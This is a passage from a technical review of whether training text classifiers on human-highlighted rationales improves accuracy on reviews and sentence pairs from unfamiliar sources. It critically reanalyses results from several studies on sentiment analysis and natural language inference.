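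| Accuracy (%) | BERT, labels only | BERT, classify-and-extract | BERT, extract-then-classify | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, classify-and-extract | ELECTRA, extract-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Rewritten film reviews (CRD) | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Film snippets (SST-2) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
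| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Mean of the five outside sets | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 |

ELECTRA's results fit the conjecture. Highlights left its in-domain accuracy about the same or slightly lower, while its mean accuracy on the outside sets rose by 3.2 points with classify-and-extract and by 6.0 with extract-then-classify. On Yelp, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.6% or 94.7%, depending on the method. The two labels-only columns also show that in-domain accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on other sources. ELECTRA beat BERT by seven points in-domain but did nearly four points worse on the outside sets.

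BERT fits the conjecture much less well. Highlights raised its mean accuracy on reviews from other sources by 2.2 and 2.6 points, but they raised its in-domain accuracy by 4.0 and 4.5. Katakkar and colleagues write in their introduction that highlights brought no in-domain improvement, although they later acknowledge BERT's gain. BERT may have gained in-domain because 1,200 reviews were too few for it to learn the task well from labels alone.

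Classify-and-extract was also far more consistent than extract-then-classify. It raised accuracy by 0.8 to 5.6 points in nine of its ten comparisons on outside data; the exception was BERT on Yelp, which lost 1.1 points. Extract-then-classify added 14.2 points for BERT and 11.4 for ELECTRA on Amazon, but BERT lost about two points on each of the three outside datasets other than Amazon and Yelp. The method's filter may be part of the reason, since a short text such as a tweet rarely repeats the evidence that the filter removes. But that explanation doesn't fit ELECTRA's four-point gain on the film snippets, which are also short.

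It is also unclear how much of the gain from extract-then-classify, if any, comes from the highlights. Unlike the labels-only baseline, the method uses human highlights, and its final classifier receives only the extracted words. Comparing it with the same pipeline run without human highlights would have separated these two effects, but Katakkar and colleagues compared it only with an ordinary classifier. A filter that happened to remove film-specific vocabulary could have produced much of the 15.7-point gain on Yelp by itself. Classify-and-extract, which is the labels-only model when run without highlights, allows a cleaner comparison, and its gains are smaller.

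To explain the gains, Katakkar and colleagues listed every word that occurred in at least one highlight, then checked how many of those words also occur in each outside set and how many are mostly associated with the same label there. Yelp shares 78% of the words, Amazon 46% and the tweets 31%. The researchers suggest that a model that pays more attention to such words might do better on other sources. The figures support this only weakly. Of the shared words, 65% keep their usual label on Yelp but only 48% do on Amazon, which is about chance, and Amazon is where BERT gained most. The count may be too crude, since highlighted phrases also contain words like "the" and "is", which carry no sentiment.

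### A support vector machine that started from chance

The largest gains in the study came from the support vector machine with pseudo-examples, and they are the least informative.

| Accuracy (%) | Labels only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 75.2 | 79.1 |
| Rewritten film reviews (CRD) | 48.3 | 58.2 |
| Film snippets (SST-2) | 49.7 | 65.6 |
| Amazon | 50.9 | 68.7 |
| Tweets | 49.8 | 58.0 |
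| Yelp | 55.7 | 74.8 |

On four of the five outside sets, the labels-only version scored about 50%, which is chance level if half the texts were positive. On the tweets, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across seeds, which suggests it gave nearly all of them the same label. Highlights improved the classifier, but it was still mediocre. The best of the improved scores, 74.8% on Yelp, is 12 points below what BERT achieved there without highlights.

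The baseline also seems to have been poorly set up. Katakkar and colleagues used fixed settings instead of tuning them, and its in-domain accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.2% as the training set grew from 900 reviews to 1,200, when more data should have helped. Zaidan and colleagues had reached 88.5% with labels alone on reviews from the same collection. Highlights might have added much less to a properly tuned baseline. The experiment does show that highlights can greatly improve a linear model that has learned almost nothing transferable, but few developers would use such a model now.

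### Training on short snippets

Joshi and colleagues trained their models on about 6,900 film-review snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They used BigBird, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, enough to fit a whole review at test time. They fixed the strength of the explanation penalty at λ = 1 and ran each version with three seeds.

Annotators rated the phrases in each snippet on a scale from very negative to very positive, and software later derived the highlights from those ratings. According to Kamp and colleagues, the procedure works down through the grammatical structure of a sentence and marks a phrase if its sentiment score is greater than the scores of all its parts. This picks out the smallest phrases that account for the sentiment, and it marks 46% of the words on average. The marks come from human judgements and show where the sentiment is in the sentence, but annotators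 did not have to decide which words justify the label.

Pairing three attribution methods with six criteria for comparing attributions with the marks gave eighteen versions to test against a baseline model trained on labels alone. The table shows the baseline, two of the better versions and three that did worse, with scores to one decimal place. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds.

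| Guided attribution and criterion | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 73.9 ± 4.6 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 1.9 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 81.3 ± 0.6 |
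| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 69.7 ± 11.5 |
| UNIREX, squared error | 93.8 ± 1.2 | 85.1 ± 7.2 | 82.3 ± 10.4 | 82.5 ± 8.2 | 48.3 ± 32.4 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 29.3 ± 33.1 |

With input-times-gradient and absolute error, in-domain accuracy barely changed, from 94.22% to 94.11%. Accuracy rose from 92.07% to 94.55% on Yelp, removing nearly a third of the errors, and from 89.83% to 95.50% on the long film reviews, removing more than half. Contrast consistency on IMDb reviews rose from 73.90% to 81.48%. If those averages are reliable, they match the pattern Katakkar and colleagues had conjectured.

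The results depended heavily on the attribution method. All six versions that guided attention beat the no-feedback baseline on all three outside collections. With input-times-gradient, five of the six had a higher mean than the baseline across the three collections, and the one using the order loss had a lower mean. With UNIREX, the learned extractor, four of the six did worse than the baseline. These differences barely showed in accuracy on SST, where all eighteen versions scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, including one that got a quarter of the long film reviews wrong.

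Joshi and colleagues also ran 17 kinds of functional tests, on which the methods ranked differently. All the input-times-gradient versions had a lower average failure rate than the baseline. The best of them was the order loss, which had been the worst of the six on the outside reviews. Guided attention, which had been dependable on real reviews, gave mixed results, and the UNIREX versions failed more often than the baseline.

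The improvement is less impressive when the tests are considered individually. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, 13 of the 17 failure rates changed by less than one point. The largest change was on sentences edited to turn a negative statement positive, where failures fell from 59.7% to 37.5%. This partly fixes a real weakness, assuming three seeds are enough to trust the result. But failures rose from 32.2% to 35.0% on sentences that were edited to turn a positive statement negative and also contained distracting material.

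The averages also depend on an odd choice of scale. Before averaging, Joshi and colleagues set the lowest failure rate in the comparison to 0 and the highest to 1 for each test. The baseline and the input-times-gradient versions failed between 0.5% and 0.9% of the time on the test that swaps one number for another, and between 37% and 63% of the time on the edits from negative to positive. The rescaling can give both tests the same influence on the average, although hardly any user would notice a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

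### A word list did about as well

Joshi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a task-level rationale, which is one list of words and phrases for the whole task, instead of marks on individual snippets. They merged the AFINN and SenticNet lexicons and discarded 136 entries on which the two disagreed, leaving about 170,000. In the training set, 93% of snippets contained at least one word from the list.

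With input-times-gradient and absolute error, the list and the individual marks both scored 92.02% on Amazon. The list scored slightly lower on Yelp (94.10% against 94.55%) and slightly higher on long film reviews (95.83% against 95.50%). Contrast consistency was two points higher with the list, at 83.47%. In these tests, pushing the classifier towards opinion words in general worked as well as marking the words that justified each snippet's label.

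The list did worse on the functional tests, where only one of the six versions that used it had a lower average failure rate than the baseline. Joshi and colleagues suspect that a lexicon sometimes stops a model from learning what harder examples require. That is plausible for negation, where adding "not" changes the meaning but leaves the sentiment words the same.

### How much weight can the gains bear?

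The main difficulty with three seeds is that one bad run can distort the average. On the long film reviews, the baseline averaged 89.83% with a standard deviation of 6.79 points, which is exactly what runs of 94.0%, 93.5% and 82.0% would produce. If the real runs looked like that, two of the three baseline models were within two points of the version trained with marks, and the one bad run accounts for most of the average gain. Training with marks may then be useful mainly because it prevents bad runs. That would still be worthwhile, but it is different from improving the typical classifier.

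Joshi and colleagues report that many of the gains outside the training domain are statistically significant under a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages while allowing for how much the runs vary. Applying that test to their published averages and standard deviations gives no significant gain for any of the eighteen versions on Amazon, Yelp or the long film reviews. The improvement in contrast consistency with input-times-gradient and absolute error is barely significant. The gains may still be real, because three runs per version are rarely enough to establish a gain when the baseline varies so much. When Ferreira and colleagues ran a close variant of the experiment with fifteen seeds, guiding attention added only 0.2 to 2.1 F1 points on average outside the training domain.

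The many versions that beat the baseline were all compared with the same three baseline runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every version would look good at once. The six successes with attention are therefore much weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence, as Joshi and colleagues define them, are equivalent in training, so their results should differ only by chance. With UNIREX, however, accuracy on the long film reviews was 74.67% with cross-entropy and 91.00% with KL divergence. Either the software did not follow the printed formulas, or chance alone can shift this result by 16 points. Some UNIREX figures may also be in the wrong place, since three of the four accuracies printed for individual marks with absolute error reappear in another table as results of the word list.

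Another worry is that readers will remember only the best of the eighteen versions tested. A fairer measure is the accuracy a developer would get by choosing a version without looking at any outside data. Joshi and colleagues report accuracies on SST's development set, which they used for such choices. The criteria with the highest development accuracy are absolute error for input-times-gradient, the order loss for attention and absolute error for UNIREX. On the outside reviews, these three versions have mean accuracies of 94.0%, 93.6% and 92.2%, compared with 90.9% for the baseline. Choosing by in-domain data thus avoided every version that did worse than no feedback, which is perhaps the best argument that the method is usable in practice. The comparison still relies on the same three baseline runs.

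The results of Katakkar and colleagues have stronger statistical support. They tested four combinations of model and method on five outside sets each, which gives twenty comparisons with labels-only training. By a two-sided Welch test on the printed figures, eight are significant gains, one is a significant loss (BERT with extract-then-classify on the rewritten film reviews) and eleven could be chance. If there were no real effect, about one of the twenty would be significant. But five of the eight gains come from extract-then-classify, and nobody knows how much the highlights contributed to them. The other three come from classify-and-extract, with which both models improved on the rewritten film reviews and ELECTRA improved on Yelp. Of these three gains, only the one on Yelp is on a new subject.

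Katakkar and colleagues did not tune their models' settings, so both the baselines and the models trained with highlights might have done better with tuning. They suspect this affected the results, because models trained with highlights on a quarter of the reviews sometimes did better than those trained with highlights on all of them.

Both teams also decided when to stop training using a measure that depends on the highlights. Katakkar and colleagues used the average of the classification and highlighting scores on the validation reviews, and Joshi and colleagues used the sum of the label loss and the explanation loss. A labels-only model has only the label part of either measure, so it may stop earlier or later. The length of training can itself affect how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar text. Neither team reports a baseline trained for the same length of time as the model with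 highlights, or a model trained on randomly placed highlights, which would show whether their placement matters.

### Newer and larger models

Highlights can add less when a model is already accurate without them. BigBird trained on labels alone classified 90.7% of Amazon reviews and 92.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, so highlights could have added at most 9.3 and 7.9 points. In the experiments of Katakkar and colleagues, BERT and ELECTRA started with much lower accuracy on most of the outside sets, and the support vector machine started lowest. Gains tended to be larger where starting accuracy was lower, but the two teams used different samples of Amazon and Yelp reviews, so their results can't be compared closely.

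The 2025 experiments of Kamp and colleagues included SST, with four small models and three seeds per model. Guided attention changed the F1 scores of BERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo by at most half a percent. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, improved by 3%, but the confidence interval runs from a 1% loss to a 6% gain. ModernBERT also scored only 0.75 without marks, compared with 0.90 for the original BERT, so this gain too started from an unusually weak baseline. These results support the finding that marks do little for sentiment classifiers in-domain. They don't show whether marks help on reviews from other sources, because Kamp and colleagues tested their sentiment models only on SST.

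*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) also found that training large language models on both rationales and labels improved performance on tasks absent from the training data substantially more than training on labels alone, particularly for smaller models. However, the rationales in that work appear to be explanations the model learns to write, not highlighted words in the input, and an unseen task is a different kind of shift from an unseen source of reviews.

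## Why are the results mixed for natural language inference?

Natural language inference models trained with highlights have scored anywhere from more than four points below the baseline to nine points above it on sentence pairs from another source. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in training method and in how good the baseline was. The task is also less suited to highlights than sentiment analysis is, because its evidence is a relation between two sentences.

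### Evidence that lies between two sentences

In the pair about the white dog on a mountainside, the premise entails the hypothesis "there is a dog drinking water right now". Katakkar and colleagues also give a pair with the premise "a dog leaping off a boat" and the hypothesis "dogs drinking water from pond", whose label is contradiction. "Drinking water" occurs in both hypotheses, so the phrase alone can't indicate either label. A classifier has to compare it with "drinks water" in one premise and "leaping" in the other. In sentiment analysis, "frustrating" suggests a negative review whether the subject is a film or accounting software.

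Nearly all the experiments train on e-SNLI. Its sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are captions of everyday photographs. For each pair, crowd workers marked the words that justify the label and wrote a short explanation. The usual outside test is MNLI, which draws its premises from several genres of speech and writing. MNLI has a "matched" test set, with genres that appear in its own training data, and a "mismatched" one, with genres that don't, but both are out-of-domain for a model trained on SNLI.

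Inference classifiers can take a shortcut by guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. For example, if annotators who needed a false statement about a dog often wrote that it was sleeping, "sleeping" would predict contradiction regardless of the premise. Highlights could in principle correct this by making the model use the premise.

### No clear gain for BERT and a loss for ELECTRA

Katakkar and colleagues trained on 6,318 pairs from e-SNLI, half entailment and half contradiction, and left out neutral pairs. They used the same models and methods as for sentiment, again with five seeds. They tested on MNLI and on SNLI pairs in which people had rewritten the premise or the hypothesis to change the label.

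| F1 score | BERT, labels only | BERT, classify-and-extract | BERT, extract-then-classify | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, classify-and-extract | ELECTRA, extract-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Rewritten premises | 62.9 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| Rewritten hypotheses | 76.9 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| MNLI matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
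| MNLI mismatched | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

With classify-and-extract, BERT lost about two points on MNLI and gained nearly four on the rewritten pairs. All of these differences could be due to chance, according to a Welch test on the printed figures. The method may still help slightly on rewritten premises, because the same comparison with 4,500 training pairs showed a significant gain, from 63.7 to 66.8.

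ELECTRA's losses on MNLI are too large and too consistent to be chance. Adding highlights lowered its score on the matched set from 86.5 to 81.9. Training with labels alone on 1,500 pairs, a quarter of the training data, lowered it only to 82.8.

The drop was about the same however many training pairs had highlights. ELECTRA scored 82.0 when a quarter of the pairs had them and 81.9 when all of them did. If the highlights were misleading the model, more of them would probably have made the drop larger. It seems more likely that the drop came from training a tagger alongside the classifier, or from the rule for stopping training, which also counted the highlighting score. Untuned settings may have made either problem worse.

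### Does the highlighted vocabulary explain the result?

Katakkar and colleagues found that annotators highlighted 79.5% of the distinct words in the inference data at least once, compared with 21.4% in the film reviews. For pairs of adjacent words, the shares were 35.5% and 11.2%. The researchers argue that a highlighted word gives little information about the label if almost any word can be highlighted, and that the same word may support entailment in one sentence pair and contradiction in another.

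The argument is sound, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. Whether a word has ever been marked depends heavily on how often it occurs and how much annotators mark. In e-SNLI, annotators mark about 6 of every 23.5 tokens, or 26%. Even if they chose words at random, a word that occurred five times would have a 78% chance of being highlighted at least once (1 − 0.74⁵), and a word that occurred ten times would have a 95% chance. Captions of everyday scenes repeat the same few words, while long film reviews contain many names and rare words that annotators have no reason to mark. The two percentages could therefore differ greatly even if highlights were equally informative in both tasks. It would be better to measure how consistently each highlighted word occurs with one label.

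The second observation is that highlighting widens the gap in word overlap between entailment and contradiction pairs. The Jaccard index measures overlap as the number of different words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in both together. The white-dog pair shares "a", "dog" and "water" out of twelve words, so its index is 0.25, which is also the average for entailment pairs in the training set. Contradiction pairs average 0.16. When Katakkar and colleagues counted only highlighted words, the averages were 0.30 for entailment and 0.09 for contradiction. A model trained on highlights might therefore learn that shared words mean entailment, even in pairs where they don't.

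Some errors fit this account. One model trained with highlights mislabelled a contradiction in which a man is "pushing" a cart of display boards in the premise and "pulling" it in the hypothesis, and the two sentences share most of their other content words. But a model also missed an entailment between two sentences that share even more words, both about a woman looking at papers in front of a class.

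The test scores don't fit the overlap explanation well. Small edits that change the label leave most of the overlap in place, so a model that relied on overlap should do worst on the rewritten pairs. But ELECTRA's score fell most on MNLI and barely fell on rewritten hypotheses, while BERT's scores rose on both rewritten sets. Both models were trained on the same highlights, so the highlights alone can't explain why they responded so differently. The vocabulary and overlap figures give reason to expect highlights to help less in this task, but they don't explain ELECTRA's drop.

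### Why a strict filter is risky for sentence pairs

Extract-then-classify lowered both models' in-domain scores by more than ten points. A more direct explanation here is that the evidence is relational, so the label may depend on one word from each sentence. An extractor that catches each piece of evidence with a probability of 80% will catch both words only 64% of the time. A long review may contain three separate complaints, and the same extractor will catch at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

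Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured this sensitivity by removing words from human highlights and giving a trained BERT classifier what remained. On a reading-comprehension task, the highlights gave better accuracy than the full text until about 40% of their words were missing. On e-SNLI, they estimate that an extractor would have to find more than 90% of the highlighted words to improve the classifier's accuracy at all. On the reading-comprehension task, where they show the comparison in detail, adding irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less than dropping relevant ones.

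The researchers then trained an extractor and a classifier together on e-SNLI. An ordinary BERT model, trained on labels alone, reached 89.7% in-domain accuracy. The version trained to reproduce human highlights found 76% of the marked words and classified 87.8% of pairs correctly. The best of 36 variants reached 90.1%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), even though picking the best variant favours finding one. This variant penalised missed words more heavily and found 86% of the marked words. It also left the unselected words visible to the classifier, with a signal on each word showing whether the extractor had selected it. Across all the variants, however, leaving unselected words visible lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by about one point on average, so it does not reliably help.

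e-SNLI has another problem, which Carton and colleagues call label leakage. The instructions for highlighting depended on the label, so the pattern of marks can give away the answer. If annotators marked only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, for example, a classifier could recognise a neutral pair by its unmarked premise without understanding either sentence. When the researchers also trained BERT on pairs reduced to their human highlights, it classified such pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, which they attribute mainly to leakage. An ordinary BERT model without that training did worse on the highlights than on full pairs. New pairs come without human highlights, so a model gains nothing in practice from having learned what the pattern of marks gives away.

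### A small gain from guided attention

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used a penalty on attention, which leaves every word available to the classifier. They trained BERT on 550,152 pairs with all three labels. In one pair, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator's explanation mentions "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so four positions match, and each gets a target attention weight of 0.25. The target for all other positions is zero. The penalty is the squared error between the model's attention weights and these targets.

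The main experiment averaged targets based on the written explanations with targets based on the highlighted words. The highlights accounted for most of the benefit. In a preliminary test with five seeds, they raised development accuracy by 0.52 points alone and by 0.57 points when combined with the written explanations. The researchers tried guiding each of the twelve attention heads in the last layer separately, then chose three to guide in the main experiment. Guiding all twelve also helped, but less.

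| Accuracy (%), mean of 25 seeds | BERT, labels only | BERT, guided attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. HANS tests for shortcuts such as relying on word overlap, and ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models. After a correction for testing seven datasets, the gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and both MNLI sets remain significant, but the gain on HANS is no longer significant. The HANS result is mild evidence against the fear that highlights teach a model to rely on word overlap.

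The gains are small, but the study includes a control that the sentiment experiments lacked. Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets, separately within the premise and the hypothesis, and trained again. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, and by about a point on each MNLI set, so the shuffled targets did worse than no guidance. This rules out the possibility that any pressure on attention would have produced the gain. But shuffled targets push attention towards the wrong words, so the control doesn't show how a harmless but uninformative penalty would have done.

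The control also complicates the researchers' explanation for the larger gain on SNLI-hard. They suggest that the gain may come from a shift in attention towards the premise, whose share rose from 23% to 51% when they guided all twelve heads. But shuffling the targets within each sentence leaves the balance between premise and hypothesis unchanged. If attention followed the shuffled targets, the model still attended more to the premise, yet its score on SNLI-hard fell. Evidently, a shift towards the premise is not enough unless the attention also reaches the right words.

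DeBERTa, a stronger 2020 successor to BERT, had less to gain and improved only from 92.59% to 92.69% on SNLI. LIREx, published by Zhao and Vydiswaran in 2021, uses highlights differently. It learns from them which hypothesis words matter and generates explanations from those words. When Stacey and colleagues rebuilt it with BERT, it gained 1.02 points in-domain on SNLI but lost 0.85 out-of-domain on MNLI, whereas the conjecture about unfamiliar data would predict the reverse.

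### A large gain over a weak baseline

Joshi and colleagues report by far the largest improvement. BigBird trained on e-SNLI labels alone scored an F1 of 46.15 on MNLI. With input-times-gradient as the guided attribution, five of the six criteria raised it to between 52.4 and 55.3, and the order loss did best. Guided attention raised it to between 48.6 and 51.3, and the learned extractor did no better than the baseline on the whole. Four of the input-times-gradient versions improved significantly by the researchers' one-sided Welch test, calculated from the published figures, although there were only three seeds.

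The five versions of BigBird that improved on MNLI also improved in-domain, scoring about 79 on e-SNLI compared with 76.2 for the baseline. The researchers write that no version did significantly better in-domain, but by the same test all five gains are significant. The model seems to have learned the task poorly from labels and then become better at it generally. Other teams' BERT models had reached almost 90% on the same kind of data. On MNLI, BigBird's best version scored 55.3, far below the 72% that BERT reached without highlights in the experiment of Stacey and colleagues. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

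Results on the LIT contrast sets cast further doubt on the gain. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose by about eight points in most of the input-times-gradient versions, but contrast consistency for these versions was between 14.9% and 17.5%, compared with 16.8% for the baseline. Guided attention reached 19.3% at best. The additional correct answers must have been spread across sets of original and edited pairs that still contained an error, which is not what one would expect from a model that had learned to compare the two sentences.

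The published LIT table also contains what must be a mistake. In its column for accuracy on the original pairs, the baseline scores 46.15 with a standard deviation of 4.38, which are exactly its F1 score and standard deviation on MNLI. Five of the six input-times-gradient entries also match the MNLI figures to the second decimal. Different measures on different datasets could not agree this closely by chance. The column therefore can't be used for comparisons with the baseline, and it can't support the researchers' statement that accuracy on the original pairs generally improved. The tables don't show which column is the copy, so there is some doubt about the MNLI gain too. The consistency figures are not duplicated.

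### How far do the studies contradict each other?

When a study tested several versions of a method, the next table gives the best one. Both Katakkar and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues report F1 scores, and the other studies report accuracy.

| Study and model | Labels | Use of highlights | In-domain, without and with | MNLI, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katakkar and colleagues, BERT | 2 | Classify-and-extract | 88.7, 89.8 | 69.7, 68.1 |
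| Katakkar and colleagues, ELECTRA | 2 | Classify-and-extract | 96.0, 95.0 | 86.5, 81.9 |
| Stacey and colleagues, BERT | 3 | Guided attention | 89.8, 90.2 | 72.3, 73.2 |
| Joshi and colleagues, BigBird | 3 | Input-times-gradient, order loss | 76.2, 79.1 | 46.2, 55.3 |
| Carton and colleagues, BERT | 3 | Extractor, unselected words visible | 89.7, 90.1 | Not tested |

The BERT results are compatible with each other. Katakkar and colleagues used five seeds, and a 95% confidence interval for the change they observed on MNLI matched runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of nearly 2. Their experiment was too small to detect a true gain of 0.9 points, like the one Stacey and colleagues found with 25 seeds. ELECTRA's clear loss does conflict with the gains in the other two studies, but neither of those tested ELECTRA.

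Training size is an unlikely explanation, because highlights usually help more when labels are scarce, so 6,318 pairs should have left more room for a gain than 550,152. The label sets also differ. Without neutral pairs, a classifier never has to recognise a hypothesis that the premise neither supports nor rules out, so part of what highlights could teach may be unnecessary. ELECTRA's baseline of 96.0 left little room for improvement in-domain, which could explain why highlights didn't help but is a weaker explanation for a drop in performance.

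The difference in method is the better candidate, and Katakkar and colleagues suggest it as the reason their results differ from those with guided attention. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) distinguish three ways to use an explanation in training: as a target for the model to predict, as an additional input, or as a prior that constrains which models the training favours. Classify-and-extract uses highlights as targets, while an attention penalty uses them as a prior. In the earlier work that Hase and Bansal review, written explanations had not improved accuracy as targets, and attention-based explanations had worked better as a prior. The inference results fit that pattern, but none of the studies tested it directly by running both methods on the same pairs with the same model.

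Hase and Bansal also give a more general reason to expect little benefit from explanations. An explanation can help only if it provides information that the model lacks or clarifies the task, and a pretrained model may already be able to work out both from the input. They tested this by retrieving explanations of earlier examples and giving them to the model alongside each new one. On an artificial task built to need such information, accuracy rose from below 65% to above 95%. On e-SNLI, retrieval brought no improvement, and they conclude that at least one of six preconditions for success does not hold for that dataset. One of these, as Stacey and colleagues describe them, is that an explanation must be relevant to examples other than its own. Knowing that a dog can't sleep while it swims, for instance, is of little use for deciding whether a white dress can be black. Inference may differ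 most from sentiment in this respect.

There is little recent evidence on highlights for inference. Kamp and colleagues (2025) tested on e-SNLI, but only in-domain. Overall, guided attention raised the average score in six to eight of their 14 task versions, depending on the model, and the improvements were consistent across seeds far more often for BERT than for the three other models. Other work has used written reasoning instead of highlights, also with mixed results. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that written reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks in a set that included inference.

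## Do the gains come from relying on the highlighted words?

Researchers usually say that training with highlights improves accuracy on unfamiliar data because it makes a model rely more on the highlighted words, which indicate the label in any source. There is good evidence that highlighted words carry information that transfers to other sources, but it is much less clear that the training makes a model rely on them. In the most thorough test on sentiment models, guiding attention improved accuracy slightly but barely changed how much the model relied on the highlighted words.

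### Why a model would use a spurious feature at all

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed the problem in a small linear model. A background factor z, such as the kind of film under review, affects two features of the text. The feature x₁ is the real evidence, and x₂ is a spurious feature, such as the amount of horror vocabulary. Only x₁ affects the label y, which is a number here:

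x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are fixed coefficients, and z and the u terms are independent and normally distributed. A least-squares regression of y on both features gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero. The spurious feature, x₂, correlates with the label but adds no information about it beyond what x₁ provides.

The result changes if the data contain only a noisy measurement of x₁. Write v for the variance of the measurement noise, and σz², σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of z, u₁ and u₂. The weights become

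weight of x₁ = aS / (S + T)

weight of x₂ = abc · v · σz² / (S + T)

where S = σz²(b²σ₂² + c²σ₁²) + σ₁²σ₂² and T = v(c²σz² + σ₂²). If all the strengths and all the other variances are 1, S is 3 and T is 2v. The weights are then 1 and 0 without measurement noise, 0.60 and 0.20 when v is 1, and 0.33 each when v is 3. As the noise grows without limit, the weight of the real evidence falls to zero and that of the spurious feature approaches 0.5.

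When v is 1, a regression on both features has a mean squared error of 1.60 on data like the training data, slightly better than the 1.67 of a regression on x₁ alone. In other data, the background factor may have no connection with horror vocabulary, so c is 0. The error with both features then rises to 1.72, while the error with x₁ alone stays at 1.67. If the connection is reversed and c is −1, the error with both features is 1.92.

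The words of a review contain no measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data learns imperfect features, which has a similar effect. They also consider the opposite causal direction, in which a reviewer's opinion determines the wording. The regression then gives the spurious feature some weight even without measurement noise. They acknowledge that all this is speculative and that real text is much messier than two variables.

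### Replacing the highlighted words, or the others

According to the analysis, more noise on x₁ should make a model rely more on the spurious feature, and noise on x₂ should make it rely less on that feature. In the example with v = 1, adding noise of variance 1 to x₂ raises the weight on x₁ from 0.60 to 0.625 and lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.20 to 0.125.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in training texts with random words from the vocabulary. In some runs they replaced highlighted words, and in others only words outside the highlights. This experiment helped prompt Katakkar and colleagues' conjecture. The table shows the results for Longformer, a transformer designed for long texts, trained on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. Each figure is an average of five runs.

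| Accuracy (%) | No words replaced | Half the highlighted words | All the highlighted words | Half the other words | All the other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 97.5 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 93.4 | 80.2 |
| Rewritten film reviews | 93.4 | 64.1 | 48.0 | 91.8 | 83.4 |
| Amazon | 81.8 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 84.2 | 76.9 |
| Tweets | 80.3 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 84.6 | 76.6 |
| Yelp | 88.6 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 |

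Replacing all the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 14 points in-domain and by 22 to 45 points elsewhere, although highlights make up the smaller part of a review. Replacing half of the other words cost 4 points in-domain but added between 1 and 4 points on Amazon, the tweets and Yelp. Replacing all of them lowered every score. (The paper's text describes the change on Yelp as a gain of 3.9 points, but its table shows a loss of that size.)

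The harm from replacing highlighted words is the more convincing half of this result, because a little noise sometimes helps whichever words it replaces. The researchers also used a set of IMDb reviews in which people had marked the evidence by editing it. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 83.7% to 85.4%, as the theory predicts. But replacing a tenth of the words that an automatic attribution method had picked as important raised it to 88.3%. The models trained without noise may have scored low by chance, or a little noise may prevent overfitting in general. Replacing the human-marked words did not raise accuracy on Yelp at any noise level.

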